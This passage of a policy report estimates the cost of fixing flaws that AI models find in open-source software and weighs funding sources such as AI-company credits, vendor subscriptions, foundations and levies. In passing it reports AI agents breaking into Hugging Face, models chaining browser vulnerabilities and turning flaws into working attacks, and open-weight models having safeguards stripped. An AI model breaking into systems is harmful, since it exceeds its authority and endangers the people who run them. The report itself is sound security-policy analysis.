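Many findings don't lead to a patch. Outside security firms confirmed 94 percent of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, but that count includes flaws someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix. At Patch the Planet, 67 percent of the reports are confirmed. If 60 percent of findings need a patch, and each takes 20 hours to write, review, test and release, the cost per patch is $3,000, the same as IFP's figure for fixing a vulnerability:

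150,000 patches × 20 hours × $150 = $450 million

The three parts add up to $620 million. The table shows how much the total depends on the guesses. All three columns assume 10,000 projects and $150 an hour.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan cost per project | $42 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Findings per project | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Hours to check a finding | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Share of findings that need a patch | 40% | 60% | 80% |
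| Hours per patch, including review and release | 8 | 20 | 80 |
| Scanning | $0.4 million | $20 million | $200 million |
| Checking | $15 million | $150 million | $600 million |
| Patching | $48 million | $450 million | $4.8 billion |
| Total | $63 million | $620 million | $5.6 billion |

Patching makes up about three-quarters of the low and central totals and 86 percent of the high one. Scanning is at most 4 percent of any total. The low and high totals are what hardening would cost if every guess were wrong in the same direction, so the real cost is probably well within that range.

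Even so, the central figure is more likely to be too low than too high. Management and test machines might add a quarter, bringing it to $775 million. The code also keeps changing and the models keep improving, so the projects would need another scan. If a second round cost half as much as the first, the total would be about $1.2 billion. A billion dollars is therefore a sensible rough target. It is within a factor of two of the published median of $1.9 billion, but that is partly luck, since that estimate covers more code and leaves out the reviewers.

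A funder could save most of the money by fixing only serious flaws. At the rates Anthropic reported in May, the model labels about 27 percent of its findings high or critical in severity, and about 17 percent of all findings really are. Checking only the findings with those labels and patching only those confirmed as serious would cost about $170 million, or $190 million with the scan. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* puts the cost of finding a flaw worth acting on at a few thousand dollars. At $3,000 per flaw, the scan would cost nearly $130 million, bringing the total to about $300 million.

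This plan relies on the model to pick out the serious flaws, and the evidence that it can is mixed. Carlini and colleagues report that hired experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model for 89 percent of 198 findings. Help Net Security describes a later check of 27 published flaws against independent scores and maintainers' ratings. The model had overstated the severity of 13, and only one of the eight it rated critical was confirmed as critical. Maintainers know things that are hard to see in the code, such as whether an attacker would already need a secret key. So the model tends to rate flaws too high, which wastes some of the checkers' time but is safer than missing serious flaws.

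Leaving minor flaws in place is also risky, because attackers can combine them. In one test, Mythos Preview broke into a web browser by chaining four vulnerabilities. The cheaper plan is a good start, but it would leave many flaws for attackers to use.

### How fast can people fix the flaws?

The fixes would take time even with a billion dollars, because the work needs people who know the code. The central estimate is 4 million hours of checking and patching, or about 2,100 people working full time for a year, while Alpha-Omega's programme has 26 engineers.

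The programmes already under way have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's figures in the table come from its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Those for Athena, the coalition of about two dozen companies led by Chainguard, come from SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). The figures for the GitHub and Microsoft pilot come from Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) and a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026).

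| Programme | AI findings | Reports to maintainers | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |
| Athena, June 2026 | Over 20,000 | Unclear | Over 2,000 patches written |
| GitHub and Microsoft, November 2026 | Thousands | 99 | 55, of which 14 released |
| Patch the Planet | Unclear | 2,036 | 466 |

The dashboard had shown 97 fixes in late May, so maintainers fixed about 23 of Anthropic's reported flaws a week over the next five months, while its models found more than 600 new candidates a week. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported. The true pace is somewhat faster, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release unannounced, and many of the reports are recent.

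*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's separate public ledger, 15 of them since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with the dashboard and found some of the criticism sound and some based on a misreading. The dashboard's 629 is the better count of fixes, since VulnCheck itself found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Those 629 fixes still cover only one in eight of the flaws reported.

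Anthropic's own reviewers are also short of time. They and the outside firms had looked at only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The new service scans projects whose maintainers ask for it. It skips the outside check, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers, as VulnCheck points out. Curl's maintainers decided that 19 of the 34 reports they published were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to judge the other nine. Curl is unusually well-studied code, so other projects may get more useful reports.

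These reports come on top of everyone else's. According to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, but some now get hundreds at once. OpenSSL has seen a smaller increase, from about nine security messages a month to 70. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they have time to design patches. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, though nobody works on it full time for that long.

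In their pilot, GitHub and Microsoft tried to spare maintainers most of this work. A Microsoft model scanned six projects, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked by hand that each remaining flaw was real and drafted a solution before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent about two days on each project. An ImageMagick maintainer said that reading and understanding a security report normally takes 30 minutes to an hour, before any work on a fix, and that the checked reports helped a lot.

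By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 56 percent of the flaws in those reports, compared with 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported. Careful preparation is probably one reason, but all six projects had also received money and training from GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, and 16 or 17 reports per project is a manageable number. The preparation also took a lot of expert time. If all seven researchers worked on every project for both days, each report took about seven hours of their combined time, nearly twice the four hours in the central estimate.

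How quickly flaws get fixed also depends on whether the people fixing them are paid and control the code. Anthropic reported in May that companies using one of its publicly available models had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were mostly fixing their own code, with paid staff and no need to coordinate with volunteers. Mozilla, which employs Firefox's developers, fixed 271 flaws for a single release. So slow patching elsewhere doesn't mean the flaws are too hard to fix. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, 2026) similarly argues that AI has made possible flaws cheap to find, and that maintainers' time for review and releases is now the scarce resource.

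Outside engineers could take over some of the work. If they did 15 of the 20 hours that a patch needs, maintainers would have to do the other five. That would average 75 hours a year for each of 10,000 projects, or about an hour and a half a week, which most projects could manage, but the flaws won't be spread evenly. If half of them are in 1,000 large projects, the maintainers of each would have 375 hours of extra work, or more than nine weeks of full-time work for one person. A funder could pay the volunteers among them to take time off from their other jobs, but it can't train replacements for them in a few months.

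### Why the work can't wait long

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that defenders could start before similar models became widely available. In May it said that it expected many other companies to build equally capable models "soon", and that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse requests and close suspicious accounts. It loses that control if it releases the model with open weights, because anyone can then download it, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. Open-source code is public, so an attacker with such a model can scan the same files as the defenders.

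The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading ones. If the gap is six to nine months, attackers could download something like Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027, so fixing the flaws it can find a year from now would be late. Stronger models will find more flaws, so a year is best understood as roughly how long defenders have with each generation of models before attackers can use it freely.

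Attackers can also now turn a flaw into a working attack more cheaply. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic used its model to turn a known Linux flaw into an attack that took full control of a machine, in under a day and for less than $2,000. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can do this from public clues alone. That would make it much harder to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready, as PHP's maintainers found in October.

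So far, the flaws AI has found have caused little visible damage. VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, or 0.45 percent, which is close to the 0.5 percent IFP assumed. This low rate is a good reason to doubt that every unpatched flaw is an emergency. But it covers only seven months in which access to the strongest models was restricted, and it leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed.

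Going too fast is also risky, because each patch reveals the flaw it fixes and many users install patches slowly. IFP cites an average of 491 days for critical updates to hospital equipment. If maintainers released 150,000 security patches in a year, some hospitals would be more exposed for a while than if nobody had found the flaws. The $620 million estimate also excludes the cost of installing patches, which could easily exceed the cost of all the upstream work.

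The best argument for waiting is that AI is getting cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, September 2026). If computing were most of the cost, waiting a year would cut a $1.9 billion job to about $150 million.

But scanning is only $20 million of the central estimate. In a year it might cost $1.5 million, which would save 3 percent of the total. Attackers would get the same discount, so a $20,000 scan would cost them about $1,500. Waiting would save much more, about $300 million, if better AI also halved the hours of human work. That is plausible, since AI can already write many patches, but it depends on maintainers trusting the results. But IFP puts the cost of cyber incidents in health care alone at over $15 billion in 2023. If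 a year's delay raised those losses by 2 percent, it would cancel out the $300 million saving.

Hardening should start with code that handles data from the internet in widely used programs, where an attack would do the most harm. Small, rarely exposed projects can wait for cheaper scans and better automatic patches. VulnCheck found that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months. It believes other people found many of those flaws while the findings were still in the queue, which means attackers could find them too.

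### Four tests for a source of money

Anyone who proposes a way to fund this work should be able to show that the money is large enough, arrives in time, is new, and pays for upstream fixes.

A funding source is large enough if it could provide about $1 billion, alone or together with one or two similar sources. Another $20 million would roughly double what companies and governments paid in 2025 but cover only 2 percent of the cost.

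The money has to reach the people doing the work within about a year, and a pledge or a new law in that time isn't enough. Money that arrives in the twelfth month is too late for most purposes, because engineers need time to learn the code. A funder that takes six months to approve a project, as Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund can, uses up half the year before anyone starts.

New money is money that nobody would have spent on this work anyway, so relabelled budgets don't count. Credits for AI models should count at what they cost the provider, which is usually well below the list price. IFP acknowledges this about the $1 billion a year in free or discounted AI that it wants AI companies to provide.

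Money funds upstream fixes if it pays for checking, patching, reviewing or releasing code in the original projects. A bank that spends $10 million repairing its own copies of open-source libraries makes itself safer, but others benefit only if it sends the patches back and a maintainer has time to accept them. Credits are also a poor way to fund upstream fixes, because they can pay for the scan and help to draft patches but don't pay a maintainer's wages.

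## Could AI companies, software vendors and foundations pay voluntarily?

Between April and September 2026, AI companies and software vendors announced about $6.2 billion for securing software. That is about five times the $1.2 billion it might cost to harden the 10,000 most important open-source projects, including a second round of scans. But $5 billion of the $6.2 billion is for a commercial product, and most of the rest is free or discounted use of the donors' own AI models.

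| Announcement | Month in 2026 | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Glasswing | April | Up to $100 million, plus $4 million | Credits, plus cash |
| IBM and Red Hat, Lightwell | May | $5 billion | Spending on a subscription product |
| Chainguard | June | $50 million | Spending on 100 engineers |
| Anthropic, Defender Advantage Fund | August | $35 million | Credits |
| OpenAI, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | September | $1 billion | Credits, training and support |

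The main cash gifts that technology companies made to open-source organisations in 2026 total between $15.5 million and $18 million, about 0.3 percent of the value of those announcements. They are the $12.5 million given to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF in March, and Anthropic's gifts to the Apache and Python foundations. The total is a range because one of Anthropic's donations may have been announced twice.

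### Anthropic's credits and donations

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations. The organisations can scan their own products as well as open-source code, so some of the credits are a discount for companies that could easily have paid. Those products often contain open-source code too. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the credit goes to scanning companies' own products and how much to open-source code. In June 2026, it extended the project to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

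Of the $4 million in cash, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The $2.5 million is exactly a fifth of the $12.5 million that five corporate groups had given in March, so it may be Anthropic's share of that gift. The $1.5 million is large compared with Apache's recent yearly income of $2.4 million. Apache plans to spend it on build systems, security processes and other shared infrastructure. The Python Software Foundation's $1.5 million, spread over two years, also pays for more than security, as Willison (2026) points out.

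Anthropic's announcement leaves out another expense, the six outside security firms it has engaged to check what its models find. By early November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, according to Anthropic. At four hours each and $150 an hour, that work would cost about $3.8 million, nearly as much as the donations. The reviews still didn't keep up, and of the 5,087 flaws reported to maintainers by then, 3,225 had been sent without an outside check.

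The project has reached more maintainers over time. The dashboard that Openwall (2026) quoted in May covered reports to 281 open-source projects, and by November there were 680. Some of the effort was wasted. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much good the credits have done. The security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, and it publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so people can later check that the finding existed. But the fingerprint doesn't show whether the finding was useful, so outsiders can't judge most of the findings until the patches are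 out.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced the Defender Advantage Fund, with $35 million for open-source security. Its purpose is closer to upstream hardening than Glasswing's is. The fund supports organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways others can copy, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a few large pilot grants. All $35 million is in credits, so organisations need other funding to hire engineers for this work.

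### Patch the Planet

OpenAI's programme for open-source projects supplies engineers as well as models. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how the company and Trail of Bits work with each project. Engineers first ask the maintainers what help they want. They then search for flaws with OpenAI's models, reproduce each one by hand, discard duplicates, correct the severity rating and write a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide what to accept and when to publish it.

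The first week covered 19 projects, including curl, Python, the Go language and Sigstore, which developers use to prove where software came from. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* counts 64 proposed code changes, 37 of them accepted, and 51 public reports of problems, 19 of them fixed. These counts leave out most of the serious flaws, because projects handle those privately. They also include new tests, checks on release files and some ordinary features, so not all 37 accepted changes repaired vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits thinks some of its best contributions weren't security fixes.

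Two results from that week are good evidence that AI can save expert time. A model built a set of fuzzers for a heavily reviewed C library in under a day, a job that Trail of Bits thinks would have taken one of its specialists two to three weeks, or $12,000 to $18,000 at $150 an hour. And when the engineers reported a group of flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web traffic, its maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. Few projects can respond that fast, but the aiohttp case suggests that clear, checked reports get flaws fixed sooner.

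It is unclear what OpenAI pays Trail of Bits. If one engineer spent a week on each codebase at $150 an hour, the labour would cost about $6,000 each. Doing this for 10,000 projects would cost $60 million and take about 210 engineers a year. The central estimate for checking and patching is ten times higher, at $600 million, mainly because the work would take more than a week per codebase.

Trail of Bits put its whole security research organisation, dozens of engineers, on the first stage of the programme. OpenAI would need several more firms like Trail of Bits to reach 10,000 projects in a year. HackerOne and Calif already help, but only a limited number of firms can do this work.

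Projects that take part in Patch the Planet receive ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, credits and, in some cases, access to OpenAI's security tool. OpenAI doesn't list payment for maintainers among the benefits. Volunteers get better patches than usual from the program, but they still review them without pay.

### OpenAI's billion-dollar commitment

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help organisations with little money for security. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to the company's Daybreak security models and products, along with training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI wants recipients to use this support within six months, by early March 2027.

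Open-source maintainers are eligible for OpenAI's offer, but so are water and electricity companies, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, and other organisations with limited resources. American organisations get priority, but many open-source maintainers live elsewhere. OpenAI planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak commitment set no share aside for open-source projects. If the seven groups got equal shares, maintainers would receive $143 million in access credits, but their real share could be far smaller because volunteers have to find time to apply, while a water company has staff who can do it. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted that the rules for independent projects were still undefined, and the application form states that applying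 guarantees neither eligibility nor funding (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*).

### Why credits are worth less than cash

Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit for OpenAI's own products. A dollar of credit usually costs the provider less than a dollar. Suppose OpenAI spends 40 cents on computing to supply what it sells for a dollar. A project that receives $10,000 in credits and uses $2,000 of them would then cost OpenAI $800.

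The cost of credits to the provider also depends on how busy its computers are. Donating an hour on a computer that would otherwise be idle costs little more than the electricity, but if paying customers are waiting, the provider loses a sale and the credits cost it nearly their full price. AI companies often run short of computing capacity, so credits may cost them much more than the electricity.

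The provider also sets the list price. After their credits run out, Glasswing's members pay $25 for every million tokens that Mythos Preview reads and $125 for every million it writes. At $25 per million, the 4 trillion tokens in the central estimate for scanning would cost $100 million, Anthropic's entire commitment. At the $5 per million assumed in that estimate, they would cost $20 million, so a gift of the same tokens looks five times as large at the higher price.

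Discounts make the value even harder to estimate. OpenAI describes the access as "subsidised", so some recipients may have to pay part of the price. The following week, OpenAI said that verified government bodies could buy one version of Daybreak at half price. If OpenAI counts such discounts towards the $1 billion, part of the commitment is money off products that recipients still have to pay for.

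The table estimates what the Daybreak credits used by open-source projects might cost OpenAI. It excludes the training and support, and all the inputs are guesses.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credits awarded to open-source projects | 2% | 7% | 14% |
| Share of those credits used within six months | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Cost to OpenAI per dollar of credits | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
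| Total cost to OpenAI | $1.2 million | $17 million | $101 million |

Even $17 million would equal the low estimate of the total that companies and governments paid for open-source security in 2025, so the offer is serious. But it pays for scanning, which is already cheap. In the central estimate, scanning an average project costs $2,000, while checking and patching what the scan finds takes 400 hours, worth $60,000. A maintainer who accepts the free scan and gets no other help is left with that work.

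Credits can pay for some of the later work too, since AI models can reproduce flaws, draft patches and write tests. If the models halved the human hours, each project would save $30,000, far more than its credits cost. This is the best case for credits, and the fuzzers built in a day make it plausible. But someone who knows the code still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

Credits weren't scarce before September. In June, OpenAI was already subsidising far more scanning than is needed under the central estimate, and it had committed another $10 million in credits to firms such as Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. Another billion dollars in credits will probably help water companies more than open-source projects that already had access.

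### How do the AI companies do on the four tests?

AI companies pass the test of speed more easily than anyone else, because they can switch on credits within days. Patch the Planet had patches accepted in its first week. AI companies could probably also pay for all the scanning. Most of what they have given seems to be new, because these programmes didn't exist before 2026, though $2.5 million of it may have been announced twice.

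The AI companies do much worse on the size of their cash gifts and on how much reaches upstream. Anthropic's $4 million and the $12.5 million it gave jointly with others are small next to the $600 million of human work. OpenAI could give more cash without spending more if it replaced credits with cash. If credits cost it 40 cents on the dollar, $250 million in credits costs it $100 million. That much cash would employ about 340 engineers for a year, 13 times as many as Alpha-Omega has placed.

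One reason this hasn't happened may be publicity. "$1 billion" makes a better headline than "$100 million", even if the smaller sum would fix more flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that OpenAI was under scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. On the day of the commitment, OpenAI also released a model it rated "Critical" for its hacking ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. A gift made partly for a company's reputation can still fix a lot of code, but it is risky to plan around because the company can stop giving when attention moves elsewhere.

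### Lightwell's $5 billion

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat announced Lightwell on May 28, 2026, as a $5 billion commitment with more than 20,000 engineers. IBM (2026) doesn't specify the period of the spending or how much of it is new.

The $5 billion works out at $250,000 per engineer, slightly less than the $290,000 that a security engineer costs for a year. It could therefore be roughly one year's pay for 20,000 people, many of whom IBM and Red Hat presumably employed already. If the companies spend it over five years instead, it comes to $50,000 per engineer per year, enough for about a sixth of each engineer's time. Employing 20,000 people full time on open-source security for several years would cost far more than $5 billion.

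IBM already used more than 62,000 open-source packages before Lightwell and had deep expertise in over 10,000 of them. Red Hat has long made money by testing and patching open-source code for customers. Lightwell extends this work to code outside the companies' own products, such as independent libraries, so some of the work is new. If the $5 billion covers five years and a quarter of it is new money, the companies are adding $250 million a year. This estimate is only a guess, but $250 million would be at least nine times what all the programmes paid in cash in 2025.

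IBM hopes to earn this money back by selling subscriptions to Lightwell, whose early users include Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, Visa and seven other financial companies. To bring in $1 billion a year, Lightwell would need, for example, 1,000 customers paying $1 million each.

According to Red Hat, the basic service, Lightwell Network, started with a catalogue of more than 6,500 repaired packages, mostly libraries in languages such as Java and Python. Each comes with its source code, a digital signature to show that nobody has tampered with it, and a list of its components. Another service, Clearinghouse Premier, is open only to financial firms for now. Its members can report flaws privately, ask for a fix to the version they use, and receive patches under embargo.

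Lightwell's main attraction is the backport, a fix rewritten for an older version of a program. For example, a bank's payment system might use version 2 of a library whose maintainers now work on version 5. When they fix a flaw in version 5, the bank can't simply switch to that version, because the other changes made since version 2 might break the payment system. Moving safely could take months of testing. Lightwell adds just the fix to version 2, so the bank can install it right away.

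A subscription avoids free riding because the vendor can withhold what it sells. Anyone can copy an open-source library, but only customers get tested backports, promised support and early warnings. This is why banks that have never given a library's maintainers any money may pay IBM a great deal to support it.

### Chainguard, Athena and Akrites

About a week after IBM's announcement, Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, committed $50 million and 100 of the company's engineers to similar work. That is $500,000 per engineer, enough for about 21 months if all of it went on staff, but some presumably pays for computing.

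Lorenc has two plans. In the first, one trusted group would check AI findings and send maintainers a single stream of reports with patches attached. Lorenc thinks this could work for perhaps half of all projects, at best, in the time available. Many of the others have no active maintainer, or one who can't or won't apply the patches. In the second plan, somebody would fork those projects, which means copying the code and maintaining the copy separately, as any open-source licence allows. Lorenc calls this role "maintainer of last resort" and says Chainguard will help but won't take it on alone.

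A fork is sometimes the only way to fix an abandoned library, but it protects only the people who switch to it. Users have to hear about it, trust whoever maintains it, and change every program that uses the original. If several vendors fork the same library, users also have to choose between the forks, and a flaw fixed in one may remain in the others.

Chainguard launched its coalition, Athena, in mid-June. Quincy Castro, Chainguard's security chief, told Poireault that banks had come to the company because AI models had found them flaws "they are not equipped to fix". Banks are promising payers because they know they have a problem, have money, and can't solve it with more scans. It isn't clear how many of Athena's patches upstream projects have accepted, or how much its members pay.

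The Linux Foundation followed at the end of June with Akrites, another joint effort to get flaws fixed. Anthropic supports it, and Microsoft works on it with IBM and Red Hat. The Linux Foundation is in some ways better placed than a vendor to run such work, because many projects already trust it and it has no patched packages to sell. But Akrites' budget is unclear, and some members may be contributing the time of engineers they have also counted elsewhere, for example under Lightwell.

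The Fintech Open Source Foundation, a forum for financial firms, set up its own alliance in June, and Nvidia introduced one in July. Together with Lightwell, Athena and Akrites, that makes at least five private efforts in about two months, besides those of the AI companies and the US government's Gold Eagle. If they all scan the same popular libraries, a maintainer could get a report of the same flaw from each of them. Lorenc's plan requires a single group that maintainers recognise, but so far there are several groups.

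### Do paid fixes leave other users exposed?

Suppose 1,000 firms use a library and 50 of them subscribe to a service like Lightwell. The vendor finds a serious flaw, fixes it and sends the patch to its 50 customers. The other 950 have to wait until the maintainers review the fix and release it.

Those 950 firms may now be in more danger, because an attacker who gets the patched version can work out the flaw from it. Lightwell's customers receive source code, which makes this easier. Chainguard's early release of the PHP patches in October created the same danger.

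Paid fixes can also weaken support for the original project. A bank that depends on a library might lend it engineers or sponsor its maintainers to keep it safe. Once the bank subscribes to a vendor that guarantees it a safe copy, it has less reason to support the original. The largest users, which have the most money, are also the most likely to withdraw support this way.

Red Hat replies that it follows an "upstream-always" model, submitting every security fix to the original project for review. It argues that this keeps projects from splitting into rival versions and that its customers' money therefore benefits everyone. The vendors also have a selfish reason to keep the promise, because until the project accepts a fix, their engineers have to add it again to each new release and test it every time. Without paying customers, perhaps nobody would have found or fixed a given flaw.

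This reply works well for flaws in current versions but less well for backports, because a project that has moved on to version 5 usually won't release a new version 2. Users who can't upgrade and don't subscribe would get nothing, and the many outdated PHP sites show that there are a lot of them.

The promise also covers only submitting fixes, not getting them accepted, which takes maintainers' time. In its launch announcement, Red Hat gives the number of packages it has repaired, but not the number of repairs that upstream projects have accepted. The number of accepted repairs would be a much better measure of what Lightwell does for people who don't pay for it.

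Vendors could deal with most of the problem by making two changes. They could hold back customers' patches until the maintainers are ready to publish, unless attackers are already using the flaw. They could also pay maintainers to review the patches vendors submit. If each of the 6,500 packages needs one patch, and a maintainer spends five hours on each patch at $150 an hour, the reviews would cost about $4.9 million, or about 0.1% of Lightwell's $5 billion.

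Open-source users are probably better off with these services than without them. Lightwell is large enough to matter, and it was selling fixes within months of its announcement. The weak points are that much of the money may not be new and much of the work may not go upstream. If even a tenth of $1 billion in annual spending led to accepted upstream fixes, that $100 million would exceed all the donations. But IBM will choose the packages its customers run, so a library that banks don't use may get no attention, even if many hospitals or small firms depend on it.

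### The OpenAI Foundation and other donors

A foundation can give maintainers money without expecting to sell them anything. The OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit side, has the most obvious means to do so. It has promised $25 billion for AI resilience and medical research, with no end date. In March 2026 it pledged to spend at least $1 billion within a year on programmes including health and AI's effects on jobs and children, as Fortune (2026) reported.

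The foundation's resilience programme aims to help society cope with the risks of AI. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four areas: protection against engineered pandemics, cyber defence, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants across them. Zaremba names no recipients and gives no amount for cyber defence. An equal split would provide about $32 million for cyber defence, more than companies and governments together paid for open-source security in 2025.

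It is uncertain whether much of that would go to open-source projects. Zaremba wants to focus on important organisations that have too little money to defend themselves with AI as quickly as they need to. Volunteer maintainers fit that description well, but so do hospitals and town councils. A good reason to start with the maintainers is that one fix to a library protects every hospital that installs it.

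The OpenAI Foundation can make grants quickly. Applications for its People-First AI Fund closed on July 15, 2026 (OpenAI Foundation, *Committing to communities*, 2026), and eleven weeks later it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The grants are unrestricted, and recipients don't have to use OpenAI's products. Fast, unrestricted grants would suit urgent security work better than the Sovereign Tech Fund's six-month process and agreed tasks.

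A billion dollars would be 4 percent of the foundation's $25 billion, but roughly all it planned to spend in the year after March 2026. Distributing that much would take more than 3,200 grants at the People-First fund's average grant of about $307,000. The foundation would have to work through organisations that already know the projects, such as Alpha-Omega, OSTIF and NLnet. Alpha-Omega granted about $7 million in 2025 and would struggle to put 20 times that amount to good use in the first year. About $100 million to $200 million, divided among several such organisations, seems a more realistic upper limit for the first twelve months.

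The foundation could pass all four tests if it chose to, but it has not announced a decision. It has enough money, it has shown that it can award grants in under three months, and its cash could pay maintainers' wages directly. The money would be new to open source, although some of it might otherwise go to the programme's other areas.

Older foundations have given far less for security. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation is one of 14 partners in GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund, which has awarded about $1.9 million. An equal share would be about $135,000. The Ford Foundation has supported research on open source, but it is hard to find grants it has made for security. Foundations like these also tend to fund particular projects over several years, which suits research better than a year of urgent repairs.

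## Could a levy pay?

A levy is a compulsory charge on a group of firms or transactions, with the proceeds set aside for a stated purpose. A levy of well under 2 percent on software and AI companies' sales could raise a billion dollars a year. But nobody seems to have put a levy for open-source upkeep before a legislature, and even a legislature that acted quickly would struggle to get the money to engineers within a year.

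A levy addresses free riding because the law charges every firm, so none can leave the bill to the others. Some firms that would never donate might support a levy because they would know their competitors were paying too. Anyone can install the fixes a levy funds, not only a vendor's subscribers.

### Designing the charge

The users of open-source code benefit most from its security, but there are millions of them, and many don't know what code they run. It is much cheaper to collect from a few hundred large sellers of software and cloud computing, who can pass the cost on to those users. A levy could also charge AI companies, because their models make attacks cheaper and produce many of the reports that maintainers have to check. But AI companies didn't write the flawed code, and they already pay for a lot of the scanning.

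A levy also needs a base, the thing it is charged on. US lawmakers have proposed several bases for taxing AI, though for other purposes. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill that would charge large AI companies 2 percent of the value of their tokens or 3 percent of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Senator Elizabeth Warren has suggested a tax based partly on the energy that data centres use.

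AI is awkward to tax. If a company sells an office program with a built-in AI assistant, somebody has to decide how much of the price is for AI. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted he was unsure how, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. A charge on all software and cloud sales would avoid the need to divide up the price.

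The levy's base should also be hard to shrink. Ronacher (2024) brings up the window tax in *Accidental Spending*. Inspectors could count a building's windows from the street, so the tax was easy to enforce, but owners bricked up their windows to avoid it.

A tax authority can collect the money but is badly placed to decide which libraries need work, so a specialist body should spend it. The EU Sovereign Tech Fund that Gates and colleagues propose would be an obvious choice, and it could spend levy money alongside money from public budgets. The law would also have to stop the finance ministry from spending the levy money on something else.

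### Proposals for open source

A writer at the technology site OSnews makes the most direct proposal, an "open source contribution tax" across the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Every technology corporation operating there would pay, whether or not it used open-source code. The charge could depend on revenue or number of users, for example, and a common fund would distribute the money to maintainers who live in the area.

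The proposal gives no rate. Its residence rule would also suit hardening poorly, since a flaw in a library from Brazil or Japan is as dangerous to a European hospital as a flaw in a library from France. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund already accepts applicants from anywhere.

Chad Whitacre, who works at the software company Sentry, would rather avoid taxation. In openpath.quest's *A Vision for Software Commons*, he suggests that cloud providers, code-hosting sites or other developer-tools companies add a contribution to their customers' invoices. These companies can already measure what customers use and bill them. Customers could opt out, so this would be a donation by default, not a levy. Many people stick with defaults, but a finance department that checks every invoice might opt out.

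Ronacher, a colleague of Whitacre's, gives the example of a levy of 3 percent on cloud and software bills. European companies spend at least €264 billion a year on such services, by an estimate discussed below. The levy could raise €7.9 billion if every customer paid it, and about €1 billion if customers responsible for seven-eighths of the spending opted out. But a large provider would first have to adopt the scheme, and none seems to have done so.

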